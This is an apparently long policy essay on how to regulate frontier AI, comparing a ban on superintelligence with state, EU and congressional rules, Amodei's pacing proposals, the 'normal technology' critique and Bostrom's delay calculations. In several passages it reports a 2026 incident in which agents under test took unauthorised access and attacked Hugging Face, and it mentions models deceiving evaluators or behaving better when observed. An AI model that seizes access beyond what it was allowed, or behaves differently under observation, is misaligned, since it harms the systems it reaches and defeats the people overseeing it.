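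A treaty would need such officials, because inspectors under MIRI's draft would have to examine training code and partly trained models, and few governments employ anyone who could do that. Inspectors would also have to find the chips, and export controls might start that work without a treaty. Members of Congress are trying to attach chip restrictions, including parts of a Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The aim is to keep chips away from China, but a government checking compliance with a halt would need the same information.

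Incrementalists also want governments to be ready for an accident. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht warned that large effects from AI might soon reshape policy and that "no one is prepared for that". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports his warning. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack forced the company to pause its training. No federal law on frontier AI would have let officials order a pause if Altman had decided against one. Since then, a cross-party group of House members has formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction.

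Campaigners for a ban draw a different lesson from the same summer. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Few incrementalists would argue for waiting either. They expect ministers to respond to a disaster with whatever draft laws and trained staff they already have, so they want both in place before one happens.

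A harsher objection is that successful small rules could make people complacent. If governments will ban superintelligence only after a frightening accident, rules that prevent accidents also prevent the ban. This is possible, but the same reasoning would justify leaving people exposed to cyberattacks and worse in the hope of a political reaction. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a survivable accident would make the public blame superintelligence, so that reaction might never come.

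### Could any of the new laws stop a training run?

Since 2025, several governments have adopted rules for frontier models. One demanding test of these rules, drawn from MIRI's argument, is whether an official could stop a dangerous model before it is built. The last row of the table is a bill, included for comparison.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Could officials stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
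| California's SB 53 | In force since January | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August | Not directly, but they could keep the model off the European market |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Yes, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |

Governor Newsom signed Scott Wiener's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

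California does not require companies to get permission for a training run, so officials cannot refuse it. The closest the law comes to a way of stopping one is the duty to follow the published framework. If a company promised in its framework to stop training at some level of danger and then carried on, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, and $1 million is very little to a company that spends billions on computing.

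The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts how much the published framework reveals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He still supports compulsory risk reports, partly because the existing ones have often embarrassed the companies that wrote them.

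New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Legislators had first passed a tougher version, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that ban covered only release, so a company could have trained the model and used it internally.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate such a model, require safety measures, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

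The Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear grounds for ordering a company to abandon a training run. The threat of losing European customers could still persuade a company to change its plans. It would have much less effect on a company that wanted a model mainly to speed up its own research, the use that worries MIRI most.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these measures. Six companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but no court can enforce these promises. Amodei welcomed the accord as support for placing independent evaluators inside companies. The accord might produce useful information, but a company could ignore audit findings it disliked.

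So campaigners for a halt are right that none of these measures could stop a training run. But such rules may not be hopeless, because legislators can strengthen a law once it exists. Wiener's career is some evidence that they try to. After the veto he settled for a weaker law, and in 2026 voters elected him to Congress. His plans there include independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

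Other rules have failed or become weaker. Fiefia's bill in Utah covered companies above the same 10^26 threshold and required safety plans and incident reports. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Opposing the White House on AI did not end Fiefia's career. He later beat a sitting senator from his own party in a primary, by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent.

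Colorado repealed much of its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Incremental rules can also be undone piece by piece, which is a real weakness if the danger is as close as many campaigners believe.

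### The emergency brake in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would go much further than the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It would cover developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would require incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk, although a provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). "Development" includes training, so the secretary could stop a training run.

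According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. A company could face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. ControlAI's British bill would allow six-month orders and would not require the danger to be imminent.

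That word could matter a great deal, because if MIRI is right that nobody can predict before training whether a model will be dangerous, the secretary could rarely make the finding before training began. Tests on a half-trained model might supply the evidence, if auditors were on site and the model did not behave better when observed. The power seems best suited to a model that has already done something alarming, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack. It is much less useful against a company that only plans to build a far more capable model.

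The bill's definition of adequate safety is another difficulty. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Regulators routinely weigh risks against benefits, but the promised benefits of advanced AI are enormous. Someone who expected a model to cure most diseases could use this test to justify a chance of catastrophe that no nuclear power regulator would accept.

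An emergency power also works only if someone is willing to use it. The Commerce Department already polices exports of AI chips, and its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling. According to a New York Times report cited by Lau and colleagues, the department handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers got in touch. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Lawmakers criticised the department for not acting sooner. It would face far more pressure if it tried to stop a large American company's most valuable project.

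Senators have been working on a similar power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act contained a similar bargain. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what California and New York require.

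Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues for a single national standard because differing state rules are expensive, particularly for small businesses. Fiefia replies that a proposed three-year freeze on state laws would leave states unable to respond to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told Schruers at a panel in December.

For now, the terms of the deal are shifting in the states' favour. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would keep more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so Trahan may have to proceed without him. Trump could still veto the bill, so Republican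 votes may matter more to her than a stronger text.

If a bill like this passed, incremental regulation would include the power to halt a particular project. Frontier development would still be legal by default, and the government would have to justify each stop, whereas MIRI's draft would require developers to justify each large training run.

### Pacing as a middle position

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers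 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wanted the means to do so if it ever became necessary. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork early, or they will be unable to coordinate when they need to. This closely resembles Barnett and Scher's proposal that governments build an off switch before agreeing to use it.

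Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

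He had thought that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because researchers would not have known how to use the time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Advocates of a long halt need to answer this argument, because if researchers learn most from the newest models, a halt lasting decades might leave them studying old ones, though they still have more to learn from those.

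His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators quite the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

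The second step could break competition law if companies agree among themselves to slow down, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. He also wants voluntary standards in the meantime because, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, "passing laws can take time". That delay is a problem for anyone who relies on step-by-step legislation.

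Elon Musk endorsed the plan but interpreted it much more weakly. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents OpenAI was still testing.

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation to pace AI development. It would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also block models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers this to a cap on computing power and would let an expert agency set the levels, but that he proposed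 no figures.

He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, and the agency could extend the wait. Safety work could continue during that time. In a chain where each model builds the next, the longest possible chain in a year would be

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4 models, or 365 ÷ 60 ≈ 6 models.

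At today's pace of releases, this limit would change fairly little. It would matter far more if AI could build a better successor every week, because it would then cut about 52 generations a year to between four and six. The phrase "much more capable" is the weak point, because a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Regulators would have to add those steps up.

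Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait of 14 days, which would still allow 26 generations a year. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is only about a ninth of the one extra year he thinks would help.

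In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British broadcaster LBC, Miotti argues that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That claim is too strong if extra time helps. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that researchers can now make some alignment failures less frequent quite quickly, so another year of such work should help somewhat. Even MIRI would presumably want the extra year, since it needs time to persuade governments.

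But Mowshowitz has found the gap in the plan, which is that Amodei does not explain what happens if the year passes and nobody has solved alignment. Amodei promises only that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, which leaves the decision to a company with a strong incentive to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz also asks him to answer a question from the blogger Scott Alexander, whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but one of his reasons, that authoritarian states might get there first, would not apply if those states had stopped too.

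His proposed law is closer to a ban than his rhetoric suggests. If an agency set one of its capability levels just below superintelligence and let no one pass it without proof of safety, that country would have a conditional ban. Miotti's position has also changed. His 2023 treaty would have created an international agency. He now wants a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and deter others from building it, and he writes that this "does not mean a global regulator".

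### Does demanding a ban help milder rules?

Leicht thinks mass campaigning is dangerous for the people who start it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he accused the field of "summoning spirits it cannot control". Once mobilised, the public might turn against data centres or AI in general and show little interest in the narrow technical rules that safety researchers want. The November 2026 elections give this some support, since voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. These measures do very little about superintelligence if companies can build elsewhere.

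ControlAI's strategy rests on the opposite judgement. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) explains why he designed a plan to take the extinction argument directly to politicians. He writes that most of them have never heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. In his view, policy groups assume politicians need subtle persuasion, and so worry too much about respectability and the range of ideas people will discuss in public.

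ControlAI has shown that a politician can endorse a ban without ridicule. According to Miotti, more than 70 British parliamentarians publicly called for its bill within three days of an Anthropic engineer's resignation and warning in September 2026. It is harder to tell whether this helps anyone pass a milder law. Britain perhaps has the most open parliamentary support for a ban of any country, but it still has neither a ban nor a milder law on frontier AI.

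Sociologists study this problem as the "radical flank effect", or how a movement's extreme wing affects its moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when a radical group in the same movement used tactics such as violence or destroying property, which made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

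A radical agenda alone did not produce the effect in the experiments. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make a radical demand but use conventional tactics, such as drafting bills and briefing legislators, so the results give them little reason to think they are helping the moderates. The participants were also judging campaign groups on a screen. A senator deciding how to vote on an audit requirement hears from companies, party leaders and the White House, and may give their views more weight than how radical ControlAI seems.

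The American record offers weak evidence on both sides. The White House declared Utah's disclosure bill unfixable seven months before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, which suggests that determined opponents will treat even modest rules as extreme. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act before the Sanders–Casar bill existed, so that bill did not prompt theirs. Trahan's tougher revision came after both the Sanders–Casar bill and an election in which AI was prominent, and nobody can separate their effects.

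Some politicians have used the ban as a starting point for other rules. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, has proposed a framework that keeps the Sanders–Casar ban and adds an independent safety agency and compulsory reporting of breaches. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the ban in the House, reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit only models capable of recursive self-improvement, and only until federal safeguards are in place. Both could plausibly vote for the FRONTIER Act as a first step or reject it as too weak. Because the president is ready to veto, a few votes like theirs might decide whether Congress passes any law.

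## The case that a ban rests on false premises or would do harm

Many opponents of a ban would reject its aim even if every state were ready to sign. Some think that superintelligence, as campaigners imagine it, is not coming. Nick Bostrom thinks it could come and that delay would do terrible harm, since about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Others fear superintelligence less than they fear whoever would have the power to stop it. The first two views conflict, because an ordinary technology would be unlikely to cure ageing in the way Bostrom hopes.

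### Is AI a normal technology?

The fullest attack on the premise of a ban is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

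In their argument about speed, they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and getting people to use them. Electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero mastered games such as chess by playing itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar process because it was too dangerous to let them learn by crashing.

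Narayanan and Kapoor also think that "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have always increased with tools. They therefore think an AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they expect the AI alone to have little advantage except in a few tasks, like chess, that reward speed. They accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They would do this with familiar engineering methods: giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and installing cut-offs that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

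They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements ruled out that impact. They also think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This is a problem for MIRI's argument about a 10 per cent chance of extinction, since that figure comes from surveys of opinion.

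The asteroid is an awkward example, though, because astronomers could take their time measuring it without bringing it closer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only conclusive test of whether a superintelligence would kill everyone is to build one.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Because they doubt the danger, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep it scarce. They also think scarcity would be dangerous, because if most products relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because most computers ran Microsoft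 Windows.

They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when things go wrong. An AI asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the best defences against phishing are mail filters, safer browsers and trained staff. They would screen orders for dangerous genetic material to guard against biological weapons. They also support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which many incrementalists want too.

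In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan press advocates of restrictions to say where they would stop. They argue that export controls gain a few months at most, because open models follow so closely behind the best ones. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict open models, then access to company models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They admit that resilience also has a weakness, because it requires legislators, agencies and many private bodies to work together competently, and the American federal government is not known for doing so.

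MIRI replies that defenders sometimes lose. Scher and colleagues point out that attacking with some technologies takes few resources while defending against them is close to impossible, and they suggest biological weapons may be one example. Even where defenders would win eventually, as they might in computer security, attackers could get capable AI before anyone has secured the power grid. These points are persuasive, but Scher and colleagues also say it is "overwhelmingly likely" that superintelligence would produce at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against. They suggest advanced nanotechnology and new forms of psychological manipulation as possibilities, but don't argue that either is feasible.

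Kapoor and Narayanan also write that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, while MIRI and ControlAI say the supply of advanced chips is one. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides want to prevent different things. Chip controls do little to stop people from copying an ability that already exists, since anyone can download an open model, but they could do far more to stop a company from training a model much larger than any existing one. A halt is mainly meant to prevent such training, so the speed at which open models catch up is weaker evidence against it than Kapoor and Narayanan suppose.

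*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the 2025 essay's view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but still opposes a slowdown. It concludes that the United States, and the West more broadly, must keep control of the technology's direction and not let their defences fall behind as their adversaries' offensive abilities improve.

### The exchange in Persuasion

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues that even nuclear weapons are tools that people control, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent pursuing its own objectives. He says its makers could not reliably correct those objectives because they barely understand their own systems. He quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside an AI model.

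In a reply that Persuasion published in July, a writer who has worked in computing almost since the field began says that the "doomer" argument rests on three false beliefs: that intelligence is measurable, that AI will improve itself without limit, and that AI will develop goals of its own.

The writer compares measuring intelligence to measuring beauty or virtue. People have many separate abilities, and a machine that passes the bar exam may still be unable to practise law. This is a fair criticism of some bills, whose vague definitions would leave courts unsure what they cover. But the danger does not depend on a single scale of intelligence. The test in ControlAI's British bill, for example, is whether a system could defeat the country's armed forces, police and other authorities.

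The writer responds to the fear of runaway improvement partly with history. Programmers once wrote instructions in machine code, then in languages such as Fortran, and now they can write them in English. The writer therefore sees a computer that programs itself as only the latest in a long series of translators. The writer adds that nearly all real processes eventually stop improving. That is surely true, but it doesn't establish where they stop, and a process that leveled off far above human ability would frighten Miotti just as much as one that never leveled off.

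The writer finds it "preposterous" that machines would decide to exterminate people, and thinks chatbots are easier to understand than older software because users can read their reasoning as they work. But that reasoning is text the model produces, and it helps users understand the model only to the extent that it matches the underlying computation. The writer assumes that match without defending it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful, accepting that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models and treating it as an engineering problem that better detection can solve.

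The writer also argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for instance by designing vaccines against viruses it might help someone create. Advocates of a halt can accept most of this, because MIRI's draft would keep existing models in service and allow AI for drug discovery. The disagreement is therefore about benefits that only a more powerful general system could provide.

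The reply still calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, which would require more of AI companies than California or New York does now.

### What the events of 2026 bear on

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available test of some of these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment and depend much less on the speed of development. OpenAI had not deployed the agents behind the attack. A long delay between invention and adoption does not protect anyone from harm that a system causes during testing.

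Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to keep capable systems from acquiring power by giving an AI more responsibility only after it had behaved well in less important work, but in the attack the agents took access that nobody had given them. They also predicted that bad behaviour would lead a developer to shut a system down and redesign it, and OpenAI did pause its training afterwards. The damage was limited and nobody died, so someone who believes in resilience can reasonably say that societies learn to handle a technology this way.

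On the third belief that the reply in *Persuasion* attacks, the incident supports a narrower claim than Miotti needs. The agents used unauthorised means in an exercise that people had set up, and they could do that without hating humanity or having any lasting goals of their own. Still, this sort of unwanted behaviour has now been documented, while the reply treats it as science fiction.

Progress in hacking somewhat weakens another argument, that defenders can make better use of AI than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders learned to use them better than attackers did. They think this can happen again, though not smoothly. Miotti reports in Persuasion that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because of its skill at cyberattacks. He quotes General Joshua Rudd, the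 head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If well-funded defenders were that exposed, hospitals and schools must be more so. Holding the model back did give defenders some time, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan say pre-release testing can be useful.

The evidence on self-improvement is mixed. Chen and colleagues' agents did more than translate a programmer's instructions, but the experiment did not show each generation of AI improving the next at an increasing rate. Amodei, who is not a neutral source, says that AI is now speeding up its own development.

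Other predictions are unaffected. Better models do not refute the claim that firms will adopt AI slowly, because that claim was not about how good the models are. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A hacking incident has no bearing on either prediction. An experiment in which an AI talks people into giving to charity does little to test the prediction about persuasion, since they had said in advance that people often give willingly.

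The essay leaves two large gaps in its defense. It sets out a worldview but, as it acknowledges, does not answer the literature on superintelligence point by point. It also excludes military AI, although armed forces have stronger reasons than most companies to adopt AI before it is reliable.

### What waiting would cost

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom assumes what Narayanan and Kapoor reject, that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and might kill everyone. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait for it.

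His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. The average living person can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

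(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly research lowers it.

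Take a starting risk of 50 per cent, which falls by a tenth of its current value each year. Bostrom gives the best delay as 9.4 years. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct from his assumptions. Let P be the risk that remains. Without superintelligence, people die at a rate of 1/40, or 0.025 a year, and after a successful launch at 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. A fall of 10 per cent a year is a continuous rate of about 0.105. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

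0.105 × P + 0.0007 > 0.025 × (1 − P).

The first term on the left is the gain from a safer launch, and the small second term is the value of ordinary life in the meantime. The right side is the chance of dying first and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The two sides are equal when P is about 0.186. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far, because 0.5 × 0.9^9.4 ≈ 0.186. Someone following this rule would then accept a nearly one in five chance that everybody dies.

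The table gives Bostrom's best delays for other cases. The last column shows the remaining risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, calculated as in the example.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
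| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The justified delay is short when safety research progresses either very fast or very slowly. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to outweigh the chance that people die of other causes in the meantime. A starting risk of 10 per cent, the level MIRI calls intolerable, would justify no delay unless research reduced it by more than about a fifth each year.

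In Bostrom's worked case, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people care 3 per cent less about each successive year. It falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good. If extra years matter less to people who already have many, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 20.6 per cent.

Bostrom generally prefers to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because he thinks researchers would learn fastest once they had the dangerous system itself to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk would start at 50 per cent if it were launched today. A planner with complete control of the timing would build it without delay and then pause for about 1.3 years. MIRI would instead pause before anyone trains such a system. Bostrom's plan requires people to keep an AGI contained for a year or more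 while they study it, but OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents.

### Whose lives, and whose numbers?

The most common objection to Bostrom is that he counts only people who already exist. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will want to wait far longer. Bostrom says he set this question aside. In a reply under the paper on the forum LessWrong, he added that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

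Bostrom reasonably answers that governments seldom give much weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. Most voters would find it odd if their own and their parents' deaths counted for almost nothing in a decision about AI.

MIRI could accept Bostrom's standpoint and still want a long halt, because it would put different numbers into his model. With a starting risk of 99 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, Bostrom calculates a delay of 35.5 years. With no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast alignment research can advance, and his model cannot settle either question. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such probabilities have no sound basis, their objection undermines Bostrom's delays as much as MIRI's warnings.

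Scher and colleagues are less rigid about how long a pause should last than their critics suggest. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders should weigh the benefits against the risks of different lengths. But they never estimate how many people would die while waiting for cures that a superintelligence might have found.

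In Bostrom's model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence is successfully launched, but he does not show that they would fall quickly for everyone. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that near-AGI systems would not save many lives quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A true superintelligence might shorten those steps, but it might not eliminate them, and any years between the launch and the cure weaken the case for hurrying.

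Bostrom warns that his models do not by themselves support a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move underground or into the military. Algorithms and chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A short pause might become a permanent ban, and enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. MIRI's restrictions on research would reduce the danger of a sudden leap, but they would also give governments far more control over what people may study.

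### Who would hold the power?

Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump White House, criticised the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence as silly and counterproductive when it appeared. He thought people were endorsing an attractive sentence but would not want to sign a practical version of it. He argued that a ban would need worldwide coordination, because otherwise someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that such coordination would create an organisation with essentially unchecked power. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, describes Ball's argument in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

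Ball objected most to the clause that would let the ban end. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had called for superintelligence never to be built, but he could not see how research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the drafters added the clause to win over people like Ball.

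Ball has a point, because if a ban can end only after research shows that superintelligence is safe, someone has to decide who may do that research. Scher and colleagues mention a single globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. The people running that project would be the only ones in the world allowed to work toward superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, also make a broader argument that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The history of encryption controls supports this argument. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends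 on encryption. The parallel with MIRI's draft is uncomfortably close, because the draft would forbid people to publish some AI research and would have officials interview researchers and track their job changes.

Max Tegmark of FLI answered Ball that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are much easier to put into practice. Another critic pointed out that governments routinely ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Mowshowitz complained that Ball offered no alternative to a world authority except building superintelligence as soon as somebody can, which would also be an unpleasant policy to endorse.

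MIRI replies that the present course would concentrate power more than a halt would. Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in history, and it might never be possible to remove them. A halt, they say, would give the public time to set up institutions first. They add that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts publication of nuclear research, so the powers needed to enforce a halt would have precedents. To limit abuse, they propose defining those powers narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control between countries.

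The warning about private companies is a good one, and Ball's dilemma does not refute it. But Scher and colleagues do not explain where the figure of one to ten people comes from. The comparison also holds only if someone aligns a superintelligence, which MIRI considers very unlikely on the present course. If MIRI is right about alignment, the race will most likely end in extinction, and the case for the halt rests on that risk. The argument about dictatorship is strongest for people who are more optimistic than MIRI, and many of them would rather prevent dictatorship with competition law, public oversight or open models.

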